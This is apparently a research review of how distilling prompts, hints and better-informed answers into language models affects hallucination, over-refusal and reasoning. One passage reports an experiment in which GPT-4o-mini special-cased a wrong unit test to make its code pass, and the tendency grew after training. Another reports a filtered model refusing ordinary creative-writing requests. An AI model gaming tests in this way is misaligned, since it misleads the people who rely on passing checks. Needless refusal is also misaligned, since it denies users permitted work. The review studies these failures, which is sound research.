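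On mathematics, distilling the best set of notes raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 75.0% to 80.9%, against 79.5% for the older method that trains on teacher-written text. The newer method changes who writes the text and reverses the direction of the KL divergence, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. Ye and colleagues also saved the model every two steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy, which inflates the trained models' scores. This objection doesn't undermine the much larger gain on Sokoban, but that gain depended on keeping the teacher fixed. When the teacher changed along with the student, the student won only 18.8% of games instead of 53.9%.

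Students that beat their teachers must have learned something besides the context. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra practice problems the students saw in training. Learning the expected answer format may also have helped. On a test of recognising harmful text, Ye and colleagues report a score of 30.7% for the untrained Llama 3.2 3B without a system prompt, while Wang and colleagues, using the same datasets, report 60.8% for the same model. If the details of testing can move a score by 30 points, part of a large gain may come from learning the format. Distilling an irrelevant prompt of the same length would show how much of the gain does.

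If a student model has absorbed a context through distillation, restoring that context should make little difference. Wang and colleagues restored it in 14 set-ups, and in eight of them the student did clearly worse. On medical questions, the system prompt raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 60.0% to 73.2% before distillation. After distillation, the model scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it.

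Despite this, the student may still have learned what the prompt contained. Training measured its responses only without the prompt, so nothing kept them stable when the prompt returned. When training also penalized disagreement between its outputs with and without the prompt, the share of correct answers that the prompt overturned fell by 7.2 percentage points on average. Cases where the prompt still helped are better evidence of incomplete learning. After distillation, Qwen2.5 7B scored 58.9% on the medical questions without its prompt and 63.8% with it. Wang and colleagues ran each set-up only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

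### Distilling facts

Instructions mostly specify what a model should do, but documents also contain factual claims. Snell and colleagues test the distillation of facts in an appendix, using 34 altered facts from a benchmark called CounterFact. For example, an altered fact might move a museum from Paris to Rome. The teacher's prompt would state the new location and include an instruction not to change unrelated facts. The student trains on the teacher's answers without seeing that prompt.

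The student learned the facts well enough to use them on reworded questions without having them in its prompt. Given a paraphrased question about the museum, it ranked the new answer above the old one 79% of the time, up from 34% before training. The teacher, with the fact in its prompt, did so 73% of the time.

The damage appeared in questions the prompt did not answer. For other places in Paris, the original model ranked the correct city higher 80% of the time, and the distilled student only 48%. Much of this error came from the teacher, which scored 58% on these questions with the altered fact in its prompt. GPT-3, a stronger model, scored 75% with the same prompt. This suggests that a stronger teacher would do less harm, but Snell and colleagues could not distil GPT-3 to check.

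A student can therefore absorb a stated fact and still extend it to cases where it is false. This is close to producing unsupported specifics, but the test only compares the probabilities of two answers, so it can't show whether the student would have written "I don't know" if allowed to. A test with a longer document should include questions about the same subject that the document doesn't answer, and measure how often the student answers them anyway.

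Recent on-policy studies measure side effects on other tasks instead, with conflicting results. Ye and colleagues distilled a safety prompt into a 3-billion-parameter model and found that it kept its accuracy on medical questions, ending about four points above a model trained with the older method. Wang and colleagues distilled a medical prompt into a different model and found that its accuracy on the safety task fell substantially. Both groups measured accuracy, which does not distinguish confident wrong answers from tentative ones.

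### Safety rules that a model must recall

Deliberative alignment requires harder recall, because the student model has to reason about rules that are no longer in its prompt. OpenAI fine-tunes the student on such reasoning, then applies reinforcement learning, in which a second model with access to the rules scores the responses. If fine-tuning taught the student to misstate a rule, reinforcement learning could correct the mistake wherever it lowered the score.

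The resulting o1 model behaved as if it had learned the substance of the rules. It was better than GPT-4o both at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers and at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. A model that had learned only to mention a policy and refuse would have done badly on the harmless questions.

These results do not show that o1 recalls the rules accurately. OpenAI's announcement does not report how often the rules cited in the model's reasoning match the real text, and its published example paraphrases the policy on wrongdoing without quoting it. A model can also reach the right decision through an invented rule, since refusing to help someone hide from the police does not require knowing the policy. A direct check would compare every rule the model cites with the specification. It would also include requests that no rule covers, where a model trained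 to cite rules may be most likely to invent one.

Later work varies the method. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trains weaker models on the safety reasoning of stronger ones, so the student lacks the teacher's ability as well as its prompt. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* finds that referring to long, explicit safety codes made models less helpful without reliably making them safer, while simple codes illustrated by cases gave more robust results. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) argues that distilling safety rules ties memorising a rule too closely to refusing. Its alternative lets the model decide when to look the rules up, so it does not have to recall them from memory.

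### Traces that filtering leaves behind

A student can also absorb a tendency that the developer tried to filter out. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote code for problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong. The experimenters instructed it in the system prompt to pass the tests even by writing a special case for the wrong one, and it wrote such a special case 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and trained the model on them with that instruction removed. The trained model wrote special cases more often than the original had. Training on honest solutions with the instruction left in place did not have this effect.

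The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the honest solutions. About half of it mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. GPT-4o also cheated more after training on this data. Two newer models, which already cheated often, cheated less after the training, though still more than copies trained with the instruction in place. Checking final answers therefore does not remove every trace of a hint from the text before them. But the experiment provides no direct evidence that models learn to claim knowledge they lack, because the hidden prompt encouraged a behaviour and supplied no facts, and the experiment counted special cases in code. The experimenters also did not train on the code alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible.

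## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

A fact about one person or place usually appears in a single training example, whereas a system prompt is shared across many. Researchers worried about such facts before they studied hints in prompts, and their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether training a model on answers that use knowledge it lacks teaches it to invent facts.

### The conjecture

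Gao's *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) stated the problem early. A model that imitates a better-informed person in effect guesses the missing information, then acts "as confidently as if it had actually observed that info". This is an informal statement of the averaging result. Gao added that developers who forget to supply something get no warning from the model.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument well known in a lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, which Berkeley News later released as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. He described a model's knowledge as a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a simple function that reads answers off the graph. The technology news site The Decoder reported an example in which a model is trained to answer "Solo" when asked for the name of the Han Solo spin-off. If the model has never come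 across the film, this teaches it to give a title without knowing one.

Goldberg limited the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. It doesn't apply to writing a story or to summarising a supplied text, where the facts are in the prompt. Goldberg also concluded that developers cannot solve the problem by choosing training answers carefully, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. The remedy would be reinforcement learning, which can penalise invented answers.

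### How closely this resembles a hint

An annotator who knows the film's title is like an informed teacher, and the title is a per-example hint that the student can't recover, though the comparison is inexact in several ways.

In self-distillation, an experimenter can test the hint's effect by removing it, but an annotator's knowledge can't be removed. Fine-tuning experiments on facts therefore keep the informed answers and vary the questions, using some that the student could already answer and some that it could not. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways, since unknown facts tend to concern obscure subjects.

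Knowing a fact is also a matter of degree. A model may have stored a fact but recall it only one time in twenty, so it can sometimes produce the annotator's answer without the hint. Most of these experiments also use answers of a few words, which can show whether a model states unsupported specifics but not whether it claims access it lacks or gives false derivations.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

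In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. In this field, "hallucination" usually means a plausible but false statement. They took their questions from EntityQuestions, a collection of short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

Before training, they put each question to the model with ten prompts, each containing four solved examples. For every prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. They used these answers to sort the facts into four categories, then trained a copy of the model on each category alone. The table gives each copy's accuracy on new questions, first at the best stopping point and then after 50 epochs (passes through the training data).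 The last column covers only the test questions the original model always got right.

| Training facts | Original model's answers | Accuracy at best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 epochs | Accuracy on highly known facts after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
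| Weakly known | Only sampled answers sometimes right | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong. Training on highly known facts was safe but not the most useful, because it did less to help the model recall facts it knew less firmly.

In the main experiment, Gekhman and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known training facts but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples did almost no harm, and deleting them changed little. By 50 epochs, the model reproduced every training answer, and the unknown examples did harm in proportion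 to their share.

A linear formula fits the decline well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned so far, and U is the corresponding fraction for unknown examples. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. On seven kinds of question that never appeared in training, the coefficients were smaller, at 3.2 and −3.0, but had the same signs. Learning where unfamiliar places are could therefore make the model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without relying on what it knew.

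But the experiment's measure doesn't quite match the conjecture. The Han Solo example is about whether a model makes up a title or admits ignorance when it cannot answer a question. In this experiment, the model got almost all the unknown test questions wrong however it was trained, so any decline in accuracy had to come from facts it had known.

One variant does address the conjecture. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which the model did not know half the answers and replaced those answers with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, wrong answers fell from 57% of test questions to about 22%, while correct ones fell from 43% to about 36%. The model had invented many of its answers because its training data gave an answer to every question.

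### What models do with unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied this directly. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B several times and changed the answers to the training questions that the original model handled badly. Their hypothesis is that a model which cannot learn the right answer to each of these questions learns one "blind guess" for all of them:

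P = the response distribution that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

L is the training loss, and sᵢ is the answer or reward for example i. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss is lowest when the model's output is the average of the answers in those examples. This is the earlier averaging result, applied to a student that treats all unfamiliar questions alike.

The cleanest test used multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. In one training set, the correct letters were spread evenly. In another, they were spread evenly for familiar questions but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. The models trained on these sets both favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities spread evenly over the four letters, while the second model's moved toward half B and half C, a preference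 it could only have learned from the answers to unfamiliar training questions.

On open trivia questions, a model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question increasingly gave that answer instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were unrelated to which questions were unfamiliar. It admitted ignorance equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, as the averaging result predicts when admissions of ignorance in the training data don't depend on what the student knows.

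Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When declining also lost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, the model declined, which earns more on average than guessing whenever its chance of being right is below 60%. This supports Goldberg's remedy only if the reward is accurate. Kang and colleagues found that reward models, which developers train to score answers, also guess on unfamiliar material. If all the unfamiliar answers in its training data were true, a reward model tended to rate unfamiliar false answers as true.

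### Students of larger models

Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output, as in the Alpaca project, would make things up more often. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of such imitation. *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) summarises its findings: the imitating models picked up mostly style and little factual knowledge, which can lead them to state falsehoods confidently.

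*Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (Wee and Baghdadi, 2024) reports a more controlled comparison with two LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each model answered a set of trivia questions. Wee and Baghdadi kept the correct answers and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know", so each set of answers described what one model knew. They trained the 7B model on its own set and, separately, on the larger model's set, and tested it on 17,524 new questions after each of five epochs.

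Training on the larger model's answers increased the number of wrong answers by an average of 125%. Wee and Baghdadi conclude that this confirms the hypothesis. But correct answers also rose, from 7,043 to 7,830 when averaged over the five epochs, while wrong answers went from 704 to 1,491. The student answered "I don't know" about 1,575 fewer times, and half of the answers it gave instead were right.

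Part of the explanation may be that the larger model's set contained fewer "I don't know" answers, because that model got more questions right. A student trained on that set would decline less often even without a mismatch of knowledge. A useful control would train the student on its own set after replacing randomly chosen "I don't know" answers with correct ones until the set matched the larger model's rate of declining.

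### Removing unknown claims from longer answers

Assistants usually train on longer responses that mix facts with explanation. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) found that unfamiliar knowledge in such data makes models less truthful, and proposed filtering it out. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared several ways to filter it. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter base model, on 3,468 English prompts with crowdsourced answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations.

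Their own method, Recall Rewrite, tests every factual claim in every training answer.

1. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, divides the answer into single claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produce an answer that supports it, and no more than two produce one that contradicts it.
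4. GPT-5 mini rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains.

About 79% of the factual claims passed. Becker and colleagues then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. The share of supported claims in the table excludes refusals.

| Training answers | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
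|---|---|---|---|
| Original crowdsourced answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Base model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Originals without low-probability claims (Wu and colleagues' filter) | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Originals without claims the model can't recall (Recall Rewrite) | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite gives the highest share of supported claims, but the model refuses to write about half of the people and makes about half as many supported claims in total. Becker and colleagues found that it refused almost exclusively on people about whom the standard model had made false claims, so some of the improvement comes from skipping the hardest cases. The model also refused too often in a separate test of instruction following, where it rejected 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

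The filter by Wu and colleagues is better evidence that training a model on claims it does not know causes it to make false ones. Training on the filtered answers left the number of refusals and supported claims almost unchanged, and the reported totals imply that it reduced unsupported claims by about a third.

The result of training on the model's own answers is harder to reconcile with the conjecture. These answers have no better-informed author, yet the model trained on them did no better than one trained on human answers. A likely reason is that a base model also makes things up, so its own answers still contain claims it has no basis for. When Becker and colleagues checked the model's answers against Wikipedia and kept only the supported claims, the share of supported claims in the biographies rose to 42.3%.

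These comparisons change several features of the training answers at once. Becker and colleagues ran a further test that kept the prompts the same, always included 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals, and varied only how many of the factual claims in the ordinary answers were known. When all the claims were known, the model refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, and 51.8% of its claims were supported. With equal numbers of known and unknown claims, it refused 13, and 39.5% of its claims were supported. When all the claims were unknown, it refused 4, and 39.1% were supported. The one difference they did not control was answer length, which averaged 16.5 claims in the first version and 12.6 in the last.

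The benefit appeared only as the share of known claims rose from half to all, whereas Gekhman and colleagues measured a steady decline. The refusals may explain this difference. Every version of the training set contained the same number of refusals, but only one led the model to refuse often. When the ordinary answers contain only known claims, most of the training examples about unfamiliar material are refusals. When even half the claims are unknown, the examples also include confident answers about unfamiliar material. The hypothesis of Kang and colleagues would predict this pattern, although Becker and colleagues tested it on only one model and one dataset.

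Later training can also reduce the problem. For OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published its intermediate versions, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 30.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 51.8% after preference training and reinforcement learning, while refusals rose from 9 to 229. Goldberg expected this kind of improvement, but the stages also used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

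### Do new facts overwrite old ones?

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different explanation for the errors in Gekhman's earlier experiment, which is that new facts interfere with similar facts the model already stores. On this account, a model wrongly places Milan in Greece because training on other cities has damaged its memory of Milan, not because it has learned a habit of guessing.

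They first reproduced the decline, mainly with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. They trained it on 8,000 well-known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on other well-known facts. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only well-known facts, accuracy stayed high.

Next they taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names assembled from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases, in sets ranging from a thousand to a million. With a million assembled names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than 4 points, whatever the size of the set. If the model were just running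 out of storage, a million random identifiers should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

Kaplan and colleagues also made partly random names and measured how closely the original model's internal representations of each kind of name resembled those of real cities. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was 0.45 for random identifiers, 0.58 and 0.64 for the two mixtures, and 0.71 for city-like names. After training on 10,000 facts of each kind, accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points respectively, so the drop was larger where the similarity was higher.

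A simple model of memory gives the reason. Let each place have a key vector k, each country an output vector u, and let a matrix W store the links between them. The score for country y as the location of place x is uᵧᵀWkₓ, and the model answers with the highest-scoring country. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes country y's score for Milan by

η × ⟨uᵧ, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

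where η is the learning rate, ū is the average output vector under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets are inner products. The last factor is large if the model represents the two places similarly. Each new city-like name placed in Greece therefore raises Greece's score for Milan a little, and the model gives the wrong answer once Greece overtakes Italy. A random identifier has a key that overlaps less with Milan's, so learning its country has less effect.

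Kaplan and colleagues tested a remedy that supports this account. They added a penalty that kept the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself. They call this self-distillation, but the earlier copy sees no hint. The model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty, and its accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15. A model can therefore learn to state thousands of new facts with little loss of accuracy on old ones.

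Models can also get worse at recalling well-known facts when the training set contains no unknown ones. Li and colleagues trained two models only on facts that the models sometimes recalled. Afterwards, about 9% of the facts that Qwen2-7B had always got right fell into the two lowest categories, compared with about 1% for Llama 3 8B. Some of this is random variation between tests, but training on questions the models could often answer is very unlikely to have taught them to answer questions they don't know.

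### What each explanation covers

The random identifiers are weaker evidence against learned guessing than they first appear, because Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before training. This excludes the questions Schulman had in mind, which the model could never answer. A model might learn to name a country for every place it doesn't recognise and still answer correctly about Milan. A more direct test would be to train a model on random identifiers, then check whether it names a country more often than before when asked about real places it doesn't know.

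The two explanations therefore mostly concern different errors, and both may be true.

| Result | Learned guessing | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| City-like names damage known facts far more than random identifiers do | Does not explain it | Explains it |
| A penalty on changed outputs protects old facts while the model learns new ones | Does not explain it | Explains it |
| Learning unknown facts harms answers to other kinds of question | Explains it | Explains it if the subjects' representations overlap |
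| Models answer B or C to unfamiliar questions if similar training questions had those answers | Explains it | Does not explain it on its own |
| The same 302 training refusals lead to 214 refusals or only 4 | Explains it | Does not explain it |

Fine-tuning may also teach a model a bad habit that damages its use of facts it knows. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan's *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) compares training on well-known facts with training on lesser-known ones that had all appeared in pretraining. Training on the lesser-known facts lowered later accuracy by 5–10%, even though every training answer was true. The paper's theoretical analysis shows that such training can lead a model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic, plausible answer, even if it has stored the right one.

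In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about some of them through further pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about these attributes. When every training question about one attribute concerned people the model had not encountered, its accuracy on that attribute for people it did know fell by more than half. Accuracy fell much less when the training set also included questions about that attribute for known people. A small set made up entirely of unknown facts can therefore do more harm than a larger mixed one.

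As the share of unknown facts rose, the model gave less weight to the person's name when producing the answer. Dang and colleagues then added a small number of known facts near the end of training, and the model's attention to names recovered. Its accuracy also improved substantially on people who were not in the fine-tuning data, so it must still have stored many of the facts it had been getting wrong.

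## Reasoning traces written with the answer in view

The experiments on facts mostly use answers of a few words. A model that solves mathematics problems may write thousands of words of reasoning before its answer, and developers train models on that reasoning too. If whoever wrote the reasoning had already seen the answer, a model trained on it may learn to write as if it knew the conclusion in advance.

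### Working backwards from an answer

Zelikman and colleagues turned this into a training method in 2022 with STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. A model attempts a set of problems, and they keep the reasoning that reaches the right answer. When the model fails a problem, they add the correct answer to the prompt and ask for reasoning that leads to it, which they call *rationalisation*. They then delete the answer from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the problem and the reasoning, as if it had worked without help. Without rationalisation, the model would train only on problems it could already solve.

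Reasoning written with the answer in view can be valid in every line and still misrepresent how the model found the answer. Suppose a problem asks for the factors of 5,959. One method is to look for two squares that differ by 5,959. The squares of 78 and 79 exceed 5,959 by 125 and 282, neither of which is a square. The square of 80 exceeds it by 441, which is 21², so 5,959 = (80 − 21)(80 + 21) = 59 × 101. A model that has already seen "59 × 101" can skip the search, calculate the average of the two factors, 80, and half their difference, 21, and write "Notice that 5,959 = 80² − 21²".

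That trace passes checks of the final answer and of every step. But it leaves out the two failed attempts, and a student facing a new number needs to be able to make such attempts. A capable student might work out the method from the equation alone, while a weaker one might learn to write "Notice that" followed by a false equation.

### How a visible solution changes the reasoning

Kim and colleagues measured how much of this searching disappears. They chose 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, solved in one eighth to one half of its attempts. They had the model answer the problems with different amounts of help and counted how often ten deliberation words appeared. The last column of the table divides this count by response length.

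| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens | Deliberation words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A correct solution, without the reasoning that preceded it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response it had written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A correct solution with all its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

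When given the full solution, the model used 95% fewer deliberation words per response and about two thirds fewer per thousand tokens. Shorter responses therefore account for much, but not all, of the drop.

In the second row, the solution without its reasoning averaged 640 tokens and included the answer. Surprisingly, the model still deliberated almost as much as it did with no help, and it got 22% of the problems wrong. Its hesitation dropped steeply only when it had both the answer and a line of reasoning that it could condense.

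### Training on guided responses

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned this model on 800 guided responses, written with the full solution in view, and separately on 800 unguided ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four mathematics tests, the hardest of which is the AIME, an American competition.

| Training responses | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
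| None (original model) | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| 800 unguided | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| 800 guided | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Training on the guided responses reduced the model's accuracy by nearly two thirds on AIME 2024 and by more than a quarter on the easier MATH500. Every response in both training sets was correct, so wrong answers cannot explain the drop.

Length is a more serious rival explanation. Because the guided responses were much shorter, the model may have learned to stop after about 2,000 tokens, even on problems where it needs several times as many. Short, correct responses written without a hint might do similar damage. Kim and colleagues did not train on such responses, and the control would be hard to build, because without guidance a model writes short responses mostly to easy problems.

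### When the teacher only scores

In on-policy self-distillation, the solution affects the student only through the teacher's scores. Kim and colleagues tested a version of this method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026). On about 14,000 problems, they compared it with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

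With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model lost about 40% of its accuracy on AIME 2024 and about 15% on AMC 2023. GRPO raised the same model's scores slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0% on AIME 2024 and from 89.3% to 91.1% on AMC 2023. After self-distillation, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 45.9% of its accuracy and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 12.1%. The loss was smaller when the teacher's prompt contained the solution without its reasoning, but the 7-billion-parameter model still scored lower than it had before training. Updating the teacher along with the student made the loss larger, probably because each more confident student then became the next teacher.

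The student also expressed less doubt. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 count every expression of uncertainty, whatever its wording. The average was 21.4 per response before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after self-distillation. The average entropy of the model's next token also fell from 0.378 to 0.248, which means it became more certain about what to write next, even though it got more problems wrong.

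In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hint was responsible by giving the same teacher a solution in one run and withholding it in another. The student was Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, which makes it reason at length before answering. The scores are averages over three competitions.

| Teacher | Solution in the teacher's prompt | Student's accuracy |
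|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student | Yes | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped the student when the teacher was given only the problem, and harmed the student when the teacher was also given the solution. Both runs limited training responses to 4,096 tokens, so short training responses alone cannot explain the difference. This is better evidence about the hint's effect than the comparison of guided and unguided responses, though it covers one small student and 90 test problems.

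Across five thinking models, self-distillation with full solutions always lowered the average score, by between 0.8 and 6.4 points. The largest drop was 17% in relative terms. Instruction-tuned models, which answer without long deliberation, did better. Two of them gained 0.6 points each after training on Countdown, a number puzzle. Of the two matching thinking models trained on Countdown, one lost 1.1 points and the other gained 1.6, so the contrast between the two types of model is not entirely consistent.

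The losses appeared mainly when the models could write long responses. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per response, the trained models did about as well as the originals or better. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they did about as well or worse. The teacher wrote much shorter responses when it had the solution, and it remained accurate. The student learned to write shorter responses too, but it did not become as accurate as the teacher.

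### Is lost deliberation the cause?

To test whether losing deliberation words lowers accuracy, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during GRPO, without a hint. Whenever the model wrote one of them, training made that word less likely, even in a response that reached the right answer. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, although less than under self-distillation.

This shows that training a model to avoid these words can reduce its accuracy even without a hint, but not that the hint reduces accuracy in the same way. The penalty also shortened the responses, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of avoiding the words. Kim and colleagues did not try penalising ten other common words, which might have disrupted the model too. They attribute the smaller loss to expressions of doubt that their list misses, but self-distillation could also reduce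 accuracy in other ways.

They also asked the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible. With the solution in view, it then used 31.4 deliberation words per response instead of 8.8. Students of this teacher did slightly better but still lost much of their accuracy. Unguided responses had far more deliberation words, 182.5 each, so we can't tell from this result what fully restoring deliberation would do.

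The teacher's scores do penalize these words. Kaur and colleagues compared how teachers with and without a solution scored the same student responses. In one response that went on to reach the right answer, the student began a correction with "but". The teacher with the solution gave that word a probability roughly 300,000 times lower than the student did. This fits the factoring example, where a teacher shown that 80² works does not need to try 78².

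The students' writing changed less than one might expect from such scores. Across the five thinking models, the number of checking words per thousand tokens fell by 17%, hedging words by 4% and backtracking words by 2%. Most of the decline in hedging and backtracking words per response therefore came from shorter responses. Kaur and colleagues say they have not established that lost deliberation causes the drop in accuracy.

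Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, provide evidence against a simple version of that explanation. They found that teachers with hints discouraged words of reconsideration both when training improved the student and when it harmed it. When they removed the teacher's scores at those words, the student's use of them changed by less than half a percent and its accuracy did not clearly change. But they tested this removal only in the training that helped. Protecting these words might still matter for a model that trains on long deliberation. According to Kaur and colleagues, the developers of one self-distillation method now ignore the teacher's scores at deliberation words because training is otherwise unstable.

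### Why other experiments found gains

That method comes from Zhao, Xie and colleagues' *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), which gave the teacher reference solutions and reported large gains. Robert and Qader report that the method raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 36.7% to a peak of 43.9% during training, ending at 41.1%. It matched or beat GRPO, and the model wrote far less text during training.

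In this set-up, the student writes short, direct answers with its thinking mode off, while the teacher scores them with its thinking mode on and the solution in view. When Kim and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy first rose and then declined. When both student and teacher had thinking on, accuracy declined throughout.

Zhang and colleagues separated the two advantages by adding a teacher that had thinking on but no reference. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with this teacher and with teachers that saw one of six hints, all ending in the same correct answer. On new problems from the same source, the student gained 1.8 points when the teacher had no reference, 2.4 when it saw the answer alone, 2.4 when it saw a complete reasoning trace and 3.1 when it saw a polished solution. A teacher that saw the answer to a different problem still produced a gain of 1.7 points.

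Most of the improvement therefore came from the thinking-mode teacher, not the hint. The polished solution beat no reference by 1.3 points, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing six hints. On three outside competitions, the student gained an average of 4.1 points without a reference and 2.3 with the complete trace. Halfway through training, a second model, SmolLM3-3B, scored 2 points higher with the complete trace than with no reference, but by the end it had fallen below its original score with or without a hint.

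Zhang and colleagues then switched the student's thinking on during training, and the gains turned into declines for all three hints they tried. With thinking on, a teacher without a hint would start out identical to the student, so the initial training signal comes entirely from the hint and the wording that introduces it. The declines are consistent with what Kim and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues found. But the training loss still covered only the first 1,024 tokens of each response, which is all of a short answer but only the opening of a long one, so switching thinking on also changed the share of each response that the loss covered.

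Hübotter and colleagues succeeded for a different reason. Their method gives the teacher feedback, such as an error message from running the student's program or an earlier correct attempt. It scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It also did better than GRPO on chemistry questions, with shorter responses and fewer deliberation words.

Kim and colleagues point out that these tests closely resemble the training material. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types. The programming set uses the same 131 problems for training and evaluation, although the evaluation adds hidden tests of the code. A model trained repeatedly on the same kind of problem can learn a direct route to the answer and has less need to search.

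They tested this idea by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training set, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training set. On AIME 2024 and MATH500, it hurt performance most when the training set was smallest. A developer who tests only on familiar problems would see faster learning and shorter answers but miss the drop in performance on other problems.

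### Answers, plans and corrections

If hints can do harm, some kinds might do less than others. Robert and Qader rank hints by how much of the solution each one presupposes. They judge the final answer alone to be the riskiest, since it leaves the teacher nothing to deliberate about, and place plans in the middle and feedback on errors among the safest.

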